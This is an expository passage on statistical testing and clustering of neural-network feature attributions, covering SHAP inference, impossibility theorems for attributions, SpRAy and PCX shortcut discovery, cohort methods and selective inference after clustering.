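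Testing regions instead of pixels reduces the number of tests to correct for. Hofmann and colleagues correlated relevance with the thickness and volume of 68 cortical regions in 1,855 people, using the Bonferroni correction. They predicted the direction of each correlation from known effects of ageing on the brain. They measured relevance by region instead of inspecting the heatmaps by eye, partly because selective reading of heatmaps invites confirmation bias. With that many people, a correlation of about 0.08 is significant even after correction for 68 tests, although it explains less than 1% of the variance. The size of the correlations therefore matters more than their significance. The strongest correlation in the study was 0.69, between the volume of the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled cavities) and their relevance. Contrary to expectation, the networks did not consistently use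 the fluid-filled spaces around small blood vessels, which are more common in older people.

Part of the 0.69 correlation may come from age alone. Ventricles grow with age, and relevance in these networks sums to the difference between a person's predicted age and the average age, so older people tend to have both larger ventricles and higher total relevance.

### Inference for an importance ranking

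The usual bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values has no error bars. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the standard software computes these values but provides no way to do statistical inference on them. Kim and colleagues offer a partial solution with the φ-table, which lists a coefficient beside each importance score because importance and direction can disagree.

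Their procedure selects the k features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output, not the real outcome, from these features. It standardises all variables so that the coefficients are comparable. The model's output contains no measurement noise, so the residuals come entirely from what the regression cannot reproduce, such as nonlinear effects, interactions and the features left out. The standard errors estimate how much the coefficients would vary between explanation samples.

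Ordinary standard errors assume that residuals have the same spread everywhere, which is unlikely when they contain curves and interactions that the regression missed. Kim and colleagues use a robust version called HC3, which takes each input's own residual and enlarges it by the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ measures how strongly input i pulls the regression towards itself.

The table also reports bootstrap stability. The procedure resamples the inputs, refits the regression and measures D, the distance between the new and original coefficients relative to the size of the original ones. Stability is the average of 1/(1 + D), so 1 means that the coefficients never change. Fidelity is the share of variance that the regression reproduces. In the bicycle-rental data, fidelity was only 0.40 but stability was 0.89, so the regression's summary is incomplete but changes little when the inputs are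 resampled. For California house prices, fidelity was 0.78 and stability only 0.64.

In one table for the California data, median income ranked first in importance, with a coefficient of 0.78 and a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.80. Average household size ranked second, but its coefficient was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07. The model uses both features, but the intervals show a clear overall direction only for income.

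Kim and colleagues state that they did not adjust their p-values for feature selection. A coefficient depends on which other features are in the regression, and another sample might have put different features in the top k. They tested their 95% intervals with simulated outcomes on seven real datasets. The intervals contained the reference coefficient in 97% to 100% of cases for six datasets and in 75% for the California data. However, the reference used the same selected features, so this test does not measure errors from the selection. A simple remedy is to select the features with one half of the explanation sample and estimate the coefficients with the other.

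Selection causes the most trouble when the candidates are nearly equal. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated an analyst who measures many candidates and computes a 90% interval for the one with the highest measurement. When no candidate was really better than the others, the interval contained the selected candidate's true value in less than 1% of the simulations, because that candidate had ranked first by luck. When one candidate was clearly better, the interval contained the true value in 89% of them. In a SHAP ranking, selection is therefore less of a concern for a feature far ahead of the rest than for one that has just made the top five.

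Bonferroni correction helps only partly. In another simulation with one truly superior candidate, Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. Neufeld and colleagues argue that an interval should be reliable in those cases too, since that is when overconfidence does harm.

To test only the order of two features, an analyst can compute |φᵢA| − |φᵢB| for each input i and bootstrap the average difference. Suppose feature A leads feature B by 0.03 on average in 1,000 patients, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% interval runs from −0.001 to 0.061, so the order could reverse in another sample. This test checks only the ranking, not the direction that a φ-table coefficient describes.

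The φ-table and the ranking test both describe one trained model. In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng (2020) instead measure how important a feature is for predicting the outcome in the population. A feature can be important in this sense even if the trained model ignores it, as BMI could be for mortality. Calculating the measure exactly would require considering every subset of features. Williamson and Feng prove that randomly sampling a number of subsets proportional to the number of observations is enough for valid confidence intervals and tests. When they applied the method to deaths in hospital, different learning algorithms gave similar importance estimates. This agreement is reassuring for a claim about patients, but it would not help an auditor who needs to know what one particular algorithm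 has learned.

### Testing the stability of one explanation

The Median Test for Feature Attribution (MeTFA), by Gan and colleagues, applies statistical testing to a single input. It adds random noise to the input several times, ten by default, and computes an attribution for each noisy copy. It then tests whether each pixel's median score under noise exceeds a threshold. If the median equaled the threshold, the pixel's score in each copy would have a 50% chance of exceeding it. The probability of at least nine of ten scores exceeding it would then be 11/1,024, or about 1%, and the probability of at least eight doing so would be about 5.5%. A pixel therefore needs at least nine scores above the threshold to count as important at the 5% level.

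The method also produces a smoothed heatmap by averaging the scores inside each pixel's confidence interval. For one network and one attribution method, this roughly halved the variation between heatmaps of noisy copies.

MeTFA chooses its threshold by dividing the same scores it tests into a high and a low set, so it does not fix the hypothesis entirely in advance. It also runs one test per pixel. A Bonferroni correction for 50,176 pixels would require at least 20 copies, with the pixel's score above the threshold in every copy. A significant result shows that the score is stable under small disturbances, but a stable score can still misrepresent the model, and the test provides no evidence about other images.

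### What attributions cannot settle

All these tests take the attributions as given and ask whether a pattern in them is reliable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether an attribution allows any conclusion about how the model would respond to a change in the input. Their main theorem applies under these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference inputs.
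- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate terms for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own term.
- Some reference inputs lie outside the range of changes that the user is interested in.
- The possible models include piecewise linear functions that can match any behaviour within that range, as neural networks of moderate size can.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the theorem's conditions on the attribution method. The theorem as stated does not cover LRP, because LRP's scores sum to the output itself.

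Suppose that a user wants to decide from an attribution whether the model behaves in one way or another near an input, for example whether raising a feature increases or decreases the output. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed rates of correct decisions for the two kinds of behaviour, in the worst case over all possible models. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

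for every decision rule based on the attribution alone. Tossing a coin achieves equality.

Two models with one feature illustrate the reason. Suppose both output 0 at the reference, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 1. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 1 for both. The first model might rise steadily from 0 to 1 and beyond. The second might climb to 2 at x = 0.5 and then fall, passing through 1 at x = 1. Raising the feature slightly above 1 would increase the first model's output and decrease the second's, even though their attributions are the same.

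A worst-case result does not show how often ordinary models cause such errors. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried to predict from attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

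The theorem concerns the attribution of one input, but a feature's attributions across a whole dataset contain more information. In the example, the SHAP value at x = 0.5 would be 0.5 for the steadily rising model and 2 for the other. When a model has no interactions, plotting SHAP values against the feature traces the model's curve at the sampled values. Averaging the absolute attributions into one score discards this information.

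Average SHAP values can fail to show even whether a model uses a feature at all, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) demonstrate in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They constructed a model with two features and data that lie on a ring. The output clearly depends on Feature 1, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring, and so is any average. This can happen because interventional SHAP combines feature values from different inputs. The combinations produce points off the ring, where the model's behavior can cancel the effect.

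The fix is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, so that the explained inputs include these artificial combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature with a small mean absolute score on the shuffled data has little effect on the model's output and can safely be discarded. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, regardless of how accurately it approximates the true SHAP values. A large score does not guarantee that a feature matters on real data, because the score may come entirely from combinations that never occur in reality, such as the height of a toddler with the weight of an adult.

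Aggregation can therefore settle one question about the whole model, given the right inputs, but it does not restore the local information that the theorem concerns. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. They prove that random queries can detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature if there is a limit L on how steeply its output can change. If the feature varies over a range δ and the smallest effect of interest is ε, then n queries never raise a false alarm and detect the effect with a probability of at least

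1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark of ten pixels requires about 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%.

Auditors with a specific suspicion often need far fewer. The multiple sclerosis study used a second version of each scan, in which software had filled the lesions, and compared the relevance in both versions. Comparing the network's outputs for the same pairs would test directly whether it depends on the lesions. Because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, any change in the output proves that it responds to the edit in that scan. The auditor needs statistics only to generalise to other patients, using one change in output per patient as the data. The edit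 may leave unnatural traces that affect the output, so the auditor should also edit an area of healthy tissue of the same size in the same way and compare the two effects.

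## How explanations are sorted into clusters

An auditor needs a suspected feature, such as a brain region or a watermark, before running a statistical test or editing an image. Clustering can supply one, because a person can look at a few examples from each cluster instead of thousands of heatmaps. SpRAy clusters the heatmaps of one class of images at a time.

### From heatmaps to a graph

Lapuschkin and colleagues begin with an LRP heatmap for every photograph of the class, such as every horse photograph in a test set. The photographs differ in size and shape, so they next shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells. Each cell holds the total relevance of the pixels inside it. Each heatmap is now a list of 400 numbers, and the distance between two heatmaps is the Euclidean distance between their lists.

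SpRAy then builds a graph with one node per photograph and links between similar heatmaps. The weight of the link between photographs i and j is

wᵢⱼ = 1 if either heatmap is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, and 0 otherwise

Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to log n, which is about 6 for 300 photographs. Their results hardly changed when they weighted the links by distance. The graph records only which heatmaps are close, so a series of gradually changing heatmaps can stay connected even if its two ends look nothing alike.

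### Eigenvalues and eigenvectors

The number of links at photograph i is its degree, dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ. If W is the matrix of weights and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, the graph Laplacian is

L = D − W

Suppose we give each photograph i a number fᵢ. The Laplacian measures how much these numbers differ across links:

fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The sum is zero only if linked photographs have the same number. When the graph has several unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number and the sum is still zero. The Laplacian therefore has one eigenvalue of zero for each piece.

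For example, suppose the heatmaps of three photographs highlight a caption, those of three others highlight a horse, and each photograph is linked to the two others of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two pieces. In real data, the pieces usually have a few links between them. Adding one link between a caption photograph and a horse photograph changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Two are still small. The jump from 0.44 to 3 is called an eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it suggests the number of clusters.

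The eigenvectors show which photographs belong together. In the example, the eigenvector for 0.44 is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), so its entries are positive for one kind of photograph and negative for the other. With more clusters, the analyst uses the first few eigenvectors as the columns of a table, and each row gives one photograph's coordinates in the spectral embedding. A standard algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, then produces the cluster labels.

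Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, L_sym = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2). Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, so they can be compared across classes with different numbers of photographs.

The eigengap can disappear even when the data have several sources. To illustrate this, the researchers drew numbers from four normal distributions centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, exactly four eigenvalues were zero. With 0.4, four were close to zero and the gap was still obvious. With 0.8, the distributions overlapped so much that no clear gap remained.

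SpRAy can also display the photographs in two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep neighbours close together. This makes the clusters easier to browse, but t-SNE can distort distances and cluster sizes.

### Four clusters of horse photographs

The best-known application of SpRAy uses PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared an older Fisher-vector classifier with a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The Fisher-vector classifier summarises local edge patterns in several areas of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models had almost the same average precision on horses, at 80.5% and 81.6% respectively.

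The eigenvalues were very different. Those of the Fisher-vector heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues, while for the neural network the largest gap came after the first, which suggests a single connected cluster. The photographs themselves also formed a single cluster. The researchers found four clusters of Fisher-vector heatmaps, in which the relevance was mainly on:

- the horse and its rider
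- a source tag in portrait-format photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding
- a source tag in landscape-format photographs

Two of the clusters contain the same prediction strategy, recognising the tag. They probably separated because of the shrinking step. For example, a tag 120 pixels wide covers 5 of the grid's 20 columns in a landscape photograph 480 pixels wide, but 7.5 columns in a portrait photograph 320 pixels wide, so its relevance lands in different cells. The four clusters therefore correspond to at most three strategies, and the researchers could only see this by looking at the images.

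The same happened when SpRAy was applied to a neural network playing the video game Pinball. Two of the three main clusters came from a phase in which the network repeatedly moved the ball up and down through one target. One contained the frames with the ball high on the screen, and the other contained those with the ball low.

The researchers already knew about the source tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so the horse clusters show that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. They confirmed that the Fisher-vector classifier depends on the tag by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. The classifier also correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car in a meadow, but it classified the picture as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it.

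The evidence for the hurdles is weaker, because it comes from heatmaps and from comparing photographs with and without hurdles. Both models found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but this doesn't show that both use the hurdles, since the result could also come from other differences between the photographs. Those with hurdles often show a horse jumping towards the camera, and the neural network's heatmaps highlight the horse and the rider's knees rather than the hurdle. Editing out the hurdles would test this more directly.

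### Aeroplanes and padding

For the aeroplane class, SpRAy helped the researchers find the padding shortcut, which they had not known about. The neural network's heatmaps for this class had unusually large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. In one small cluster, most of the relevance was along the top and bottom edges of the images.

The researchers scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, padded the missing strips by repeating the border pixels, and then cropped the result slightly. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue sky.

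To check whether the network used these strips, they prepared the photographs in other ways and compared the outputs for "aeroplane":

- mirroring the image content into the strips
- cropping the photograph to a square, which removes the need for strips
- filling the strips with sky blue, a random uniform colour or random noise

On average, every alternative lowered the output for aeroplane photographs. Random noise lowered it the most, a random uniform colour less, and sky blue less still. For photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the output, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. The rise was larger in landscape photographs, whose strips are at the top and bottom, than in portrait photographs, whose strips are at the sides.

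The colour comparison best isolates the effect of the strips, because cropping also enlarges the aeroplane and removes some of its surroundings. The network depends only partly on the strips, and across the whole class most of its relevance was on the aeroplanes themselves.

The aeroplane photographs also show why SpRAy clusters heatmaps instead of images. Clustering the images separated aeroplanes in a clear sky from aeroplanes on the ground. This difference is real, but it does not show that the network responds to the padding.

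### What the settings can change

Grid resolution affects which heatmaps count as similar. A coarse grid tolerates small shifts in position, but it merges neighbouring features, and positive and negative relevance in the same cell cancel out. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained qualitatively the same results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50. This suggests that the choice of resolution matters little for a feature as conspicuous as the source tag, which received a lot of relevance in a fixed corner, but it is weaker evidence for faint or scattered features.

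No choice of grid corrects for a feature that appears in different places from image to image. Suppose one heatmap has a relevance of 1 in only the bottom-left cell, another has 1 in only the bottom-right cell, and both come from the same watermark. The distance between them is √2. A heatmap with a relevance of 1 in only a central cell, where there is a horse, is also √2 from each of them. Watermarks in random corners would therefore tend to form four clusters, or none if each corner has too few examples.

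The scale of the heatmaps also affects the clusters, because confident predictions have larger LRP scores. Without normalisation, a cluster may contain predictions that have little in common except a similar level of confidence.

The number of neighbours k controls how widely photographs are linked. If k is too small, the graph breaks into fragments, and if it is too large, links between different strategies merge their clusters. With k = 6, every photograph is linked to at least six others, so an unconnected piece contains at least seven photographs, and a shortcut in three of 300 photographs cannot form its own piece, however distinctive its heatmaps are. Some versions of spectral clustering instead use graded weights, such as wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²/2σ²) for heatmaps sᵢ and sⱼ, where the width σ has the same role as k.

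The analyst must also choose the number of clusters, since k-means returns as many as requested. The eigengap can guide this choice, but it can miss patterns. For example, the Fisher-vector classifier reacted strongly to empty background in the upper part of aeroplane photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this in the t-SNE display, but it was much less apparent in the eigenvalues.

An analyst can also compute the attributions at a layer inside the network. Input heatmaps show where the relevance is, while attributions at an inner layer show which of the network's features received it, so the same predictions may fall into different clusters depending on the layer used.

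### Which classes to inspect first

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so a person can compare their eigenvalues by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the classes by their second eigenvalue, which is close to zero when the graph nearly splits into disconnected parts. For the Fisher-vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before cars in third. The boat heatmaps showed that this classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around them.

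ImageNet's standard benchmark has 1,000 classes, too many for this kind of inspection. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore give each class a score for how well its clusters separate. They calculate the score from the spectral embedding. If xᵢ is the row for image i, μₖ is the average of cluster k, and μ is the average of all images, the scatter within and between clusters is

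S_w = Σₖ Σ_{i in k} (xᵢ − μₖ)(xᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ

S_b = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, finds the directions in which the scatter between clusters (S_b) is largest relative to the scatter within them (S_w). This ratio gives the separability R. In one dimension, the ratio is S_b/S_w. If one cluster has points at −1.1 and −0.9 and the other has points at 0.9 and 1.1, the ratio is 2/0.04 = 50. If the first cluster's points are at −1.5 and −0.5 and the second's are at 0.5 and 1.5, the cluster averages are the same but the ratio is only 2/1 = 2.

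The number of clusters is unknown, so Anders and colleagues compute R for several clusterings of the same class, with different numbers of clusters, and average the results:

τ = (1/m) Σ R(C)

where the sum runs over the m clusterings C. A person then starts with the classes that have the highest τ.

This definition of S_b counts each cluster once, regardless of its size, which helps small clusters stand out. If two clusters of equal size are one unit apart, S_b is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If one contains only 5% of the images, S_b is 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.9. This helps when looking for rare shortcuts, but a handful of corrupted images could raise S_b in the same way.

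A class with a high τ is worth inspecting, but the high τ is not evidence of a shortcut. Photographs of boats under sail could separate just as clearly from photographs of boats with engines, for legitimate reasons. A low τ does not rule out a shortcut either. If every photograph in a class had the same watermark in the same place, all the heatmaps might highlight it and form one uniform cluster.

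Anders and colleagues also changed the display by applying t-SNE, or the similar algorithm UMAP, to the spectral embedding instead of the original graph. The groups on the screen then match the cluster labels more closely. However, the labels come from the same embedding, so the match is not independent evidence that the clusters are real.

### From pixels to concepts

Attributions inside the network can avoid the problem of moving features. In a convolutional network, each layer consists of channels, each of which applies one feature detector at every position in the image. One channel might respond to feathers and another to water. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduced prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which add up the relevance in each channel over all positions. This gives each prediction a vector ν with one relevance score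 per channel.

For each class, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of the training images. This model assumes that the vectors come from several overlapping clouds, each with a normal distribution:

p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the weight of cloud i, μᵢ is its centre, and the covariance matrix Cᵢ describes its spread. The weights sum to 1. Each centre is a prototype, meaning a typical way of using the channels to predict the class. The software shows a prototype by displaying the training image closest to the centre, along with example images for the most relevant channels.

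PCX can also check a new prediction by computing the log-likelihood, log p(ν), and flagging the prediction if this value is unusually low. The difference ν − μᵢ from the nearest prototype then shows which channels received more or less relevance than usual. In an example by Dreyer and colleagues, a picture classified as a flamingo had too much relevance on water and too little on red colour.

Suppose a flamingo prototype has an average relevance of 0.4 on red and 0.2 on water, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. A picture with 0.2 on red and 0.5 on water is two standard deviations below the average for red and three above the average for water. Its log-likelihood under this prototype is ½(2² + 3²) = 6.5 lower than at the centre. If red and water usually rose and fell together, the covariance matrix would capture this, and the combination would be even less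 likely.

To test whether relevance is better suited to this than the channels' raw activity, Dreyer and colleagues fitted one prototype to each of eight related animal classes from ImageNet, such as eight kinds of cat. They then assigned new images to the most likely prototype. The results for three networks, averaged over several layers, were:

| Scores per channel | VGG | ResNet | EfficientNet |
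|---|---|---|---|
| LRP relevance | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| Maximum activity | 27.5% | 39.5% | 36.1% |

Guessing would give 12.5%. Relevance does better, probably because it leaves out features that are in the image but do not influence the class. Prototypes from activity were slightly more stable when the researchers refitted them on different parts of the data. The true groups in this test were whole classes, so the test does not show that several prototypes within one class correspond to different strategies.

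The likelihood was also good at detecting images from a foreign source. For networks trained on 200 bird species, its average detection score (the area under the curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) was 98, compared with 92 for a simple method that uses the network's confidence. For networks trained on two other datasets, an existing method called Energy was slightly better on average.

An unusual prediction may still be correct, and a shortcut may be so common that PCX classifies predictions based on it as typical. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag, for example, the tag could get its own prototype. Dreyer and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the prototypes as well as the outliers. They found a watermark in the prototype of one ImageNet class.

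PCX assumes that each channel represents one concept, but a channel may respond to several unrelated things, and a concept may be spread over many channels. PCX also sums over positions, which discards location information that is sometimes important. For example, blue sky behind an aeroplane and blue padding at the edge of the image might activate the same channels, so PCX could merge two strategies that the pixel heatmaps kept apart.

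Fitting the mixture also takes a lot of data. A full covariance matrix for 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, while a typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when data are scarce, and that users have to set the number of prototypes. In their tests, adding prototypes improved the assignments but made the prototypes less stable.

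In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) used PCX on a network that detects cars in drone images of a flood. They asked for four clusters and obtained white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixture of blurry cars, which made up 11% of the training samples. They conclude that the network developed four strategies for detecting cars, but they had set the number of clusters themselves, and a different setting would have given a different number of strategies.

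The relevance scores in this analysis came from the network's stem, the layers nearest the input, where channels tend to respond to simple properties such as colours and edges. That may be why three of the clusters differ mainly in colour. At a deeper layer, white and dark cars might have shared a prototype. The blurry cluster still gives users a reason to be careful with similar detections. In one example, PCX flagged a false detection in which the network had mistaken a roof window for a white car. The channel for the side windows of white vehicles had received far more relevance than usual. Heydari and colleagues present this as an illustration, so it does not show how often the method catches such errors.

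### Cohorts and regions

SpRAy and PCX group predictions with similar attributions, even if the inputs have nothing else in common. Someone then has to work out what the members of each cluster share. For tables with meaningful columns, an analyst can instead ask for clusters that come with a description, such as "patients over 60 with low blood pressure". Researchers call these clusters cohorts or regions.

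*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires that cohorts occupy separate parts of the input space. Clustering by attributions alone fails this requirement because distant inputs can have similar scores. For example, a model might give body temperature a high score in patients at 34 °C and at 40 °C but a low one at 37 °C. Clustering by the size of the scores would put the coldest and hottest patients together, even though the healthy patients' temperatures lie between theirs. Separate cohorts would require three temperature ranges, two of which have nearly the same explanation. As with the portrait and landscape tags, there would be more cohorts than different explanations.

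CohEx gives each cohort a centre in the input space and assigns every input to the nearest one. It then looks for centres that make the attributions within each cohort as similar as possible, with a penalty for using too many cohorts. It recomputes the attributions whenever the cohorts change, using only members of the same cohort as background.

A model discussed by Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, shows why recomputing can help. The model uses features 1 and 2 when X₆ is zero or negative and features 3 and 4 when X₆ is positive:

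f = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0

f = a₃X₃ + a₄X₄ if X₆ > 0

For an input with X₆ ≤ 0, feature 3 has no effect on the output unless X₆ changes. Its SHAP value is usually not zero, though, because SHAP also includes feature 3's contribution when X₆ is unknown. If the features are independent and X₆ is positive half the time, the SHAP value is ¼·a₃(x₃ − E[X₃]) where the model ignores feature 3 and ¾·a₃(x₃ − E[X₃]) where it uses it. The two regions therefore differ less in the attributions than in the model, which makes them harder to find by clustering. If the background contains only inputs with X₆ ≤ 0, the SHAP value of feature 3 in that region is correctly zero.

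Meng and colleagues tested this on a model of bicycle rentals by changing its predictions outside a cohort and measuring how much the cohort's explanation changed. The average change was 0.50 for CohEx and between 2.5 and 3.6 for three other methods. But CohEx produced quite different cohorts when the researchers ran it repeatedly on the same data. The cohorts' agreement was only 44%, on a scale where 100% means identical cohorts and 0% means no more agreement than chance. REPID, which splits the data with a decision tree, scored 100%.

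A decision tree also produces readable rules, such as "temperature below 15 °C on a working day". CohEx assigns cohorts by a definite rule too, but "closer to this centre than to the other three" is hard to interpret when the centre has a dozen coordinates. Meng and colleagues suggest that future work define cohorts more strictly, using tags or rules.

Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, measures a feature's importance by how much worse the outcome can be predicted without it, which requires training another model that lacks the feature. It first clusters the inputs by these importance scores, then turns each cluster into a region of the input space. It assigns each new input to the cluster whose members are closest to it overall. Every input in a region receives the region's average importance as its explanation. Like the measure by Williamson and Feng, R-LOCO describes how useful a feature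 is for prediction more than how one trained model works.

Amoukou and Brunel point out that inputs with similar importance scores can be far apart, which can cause errors when the method assigns new inputs to clusters. Suppose one cluster contains patients at 34 °C and 40 °C in equal numbers, and another of the same size contains patients at 37 °C. A new patient at 39 °C is on average 3 degrees from the members of the first cluster but only 2 from those of the second. The method would give this feverish patient the explanation for people with a normal temperature.

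All these methods need a meaningful distance between inputs. Standardised columns in a table often provide one, but the pixel values of two horse photographs do not. Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on images, but only on handwritten digits that were already cropped and centred. For ordinary photographs, an auditor could describe each image with tags such as "has a caption" or "portrait format" and look for rules based on those tags. The auditor can then check such a rule on new photographs without computing attributions, and can use it to decide what to edit in an intervention check.

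## Why clusters can appear where no groups exist

Most clustering algorithms return clusters from any data. k-means divides a table into as many clusters as the analyst requests. Hierarchical clustering starts with every input on its own and keeps merging the two most similar clusters, so it always has some clusters to report when the analyst stops it. Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, point out that this happens even when all the observations come from a single population. Clusters of attributions therefore leave three questions open:

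- Do the attributions have any cluster structure at all?
- Would the same clusters come back with other inputs, another trained model or another attribution method?
- Do the clusters mean what their labels say?

Clusters can pass a check on one of these questions and still fail the others.

### One population split in two

Suppose an analyst draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and splits them at the median. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, a difference of 1.6. The standard deviation within each half is only about 0.6, because each half covers one side of the bell curve. An ordinary t-test gives

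t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

The p-value is below 10⁻²⁰, although there is only one population. Running k-means with two clusters would give nearly the same split, because it searches for the split with the least spread within clusters.

The t-test assumes that the analyst fixed the two halves without looking at the numbers. Two random halves would typically differ by about 0.2, but sorting the numbers by size before splitting them guarantees a much larger difference. Statisticians call it double dipping when someone uses the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. An auditor double dips by clustering heatmaps, noticing that one cluster has high relevance in the bottom corner, and then testing whether that corner gets more relevance in this cluster than in the others.

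Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, ran almost the same experiment 2,000 times, each time taking 200 draws from one normal distribution and splitting them into two clusters with hierarchical clustering. The t-test's p-values were far too small. The error is worst when there are no groups. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters contained the true value 37% of the time in pure noise, 86% with moderately separated groups and 91% with strongly separated ones.

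### A p-value that accounts for the clustering

Selective inference corrects for testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2022) presents such a test for the difference between two clusters. The test assumes that the clusters' true means are equal and uses only the data sets from which the algorithm would return these same two clusters. The p-value is the share of those data sets in which the clusters differ by at least as much as in the real data.

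To calculate it, the software moves the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their means, leaving everything else in place. It works out at which distances the algorithm still returns the same clusters. If d is the observed distance and S is the set of distances that reproduce the clusters, then

p = P(φ ≥ d | φ ∈ S)

where φ is the distance that chance would produce between clusters fixed in advance. In one example by Gao and colleagues, d is 4 and S contains every distance from 2.8 upwards.

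The median split shows why this works. The same halves come back only while every number in the upper half stays above every number in the lower half. They can therefore move together only by the gap between the two middle numbers, which is typically about 0.025. S then begins at 1.575. For halves fixed in advance, φ is the absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation 0.2, so

p = P(φ ≥ 1.6) / P(φ ≥ 1.575) ≈ 0.37

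If the gap were 0.1, S would begin at 1.5 and the p-value would be about 0.02. The split guarantees a large difference between the halves, so that difference is no longer evidence on its own. In this example, the evidence for two groups comes from the empty space between them.

### Why splitting the sample is not enough

Clustering one half of the inputs and running the t-test on the other half does not solve the problem, because the inputs in the second half have no cluster labels until the analyst assigns them. In the example, the first 50 numbers would give a cut near 0, and the analyst would then sort the other 50 into those above and those below 0. These two groups would again differ by about 1.6, with a t statistic of about 9, because the analyst used the same values to assign the labels and to run the test. Gao and colleagues found extremely inflated error rates when they tried this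 with hierarchical clustering. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, found the same for k-means.

Splitting each value instead of the sample does work in some cases. Neufeld and colleagues describe this approach, called data thinning. For a normally distributed value Y with known variance σ², the analyst draws random noise ζ with variance σ²/4 and computes

Y₁ = Y/2 + ζ and Y₂ = Y/2 − ζ

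The two parts are statistically independent. Every input appears in both, so the analyst can find clusters in Y₁ and use the same labels to test for a difference in Y₂. But the analyst has to know σ² to give the noise the right variance.

### k-means, single features and unknown covariance

The test for hierarchical clustering doesn't carry over directly to k-means, which repeatedly assigns inputs to the nearest centre and recomputes the centres. Many sequences of assignments, possibly too many to list, can lead to the same final clusters. Chen and Witten therefore compare the real data only with data sets that produce the same assignments at every step. The test remains valid, but the extra restriction makes it less likely to detect real differences.

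Analysts usually also want to know which features distinguish two clusters, because they use those features to label the clusters. Chen and Gao simulated two groups that differed in only two of ten correlated features. After clustering, ordinary tests still gave far too small p-values for features that did not differ. Their selective test examines one feature at a time and accounts for its correlation with the others. Hivert and colleagues developed similar tests, along with one that checks whether a feature's distribution has more than one peak. They also found that a third cluster between two others can keep a test from detecting a real separation between the outer two. The outer clusters cannot move together without running into the middle one, so Hivert and colleagues combine the results for neighbouring pairs.

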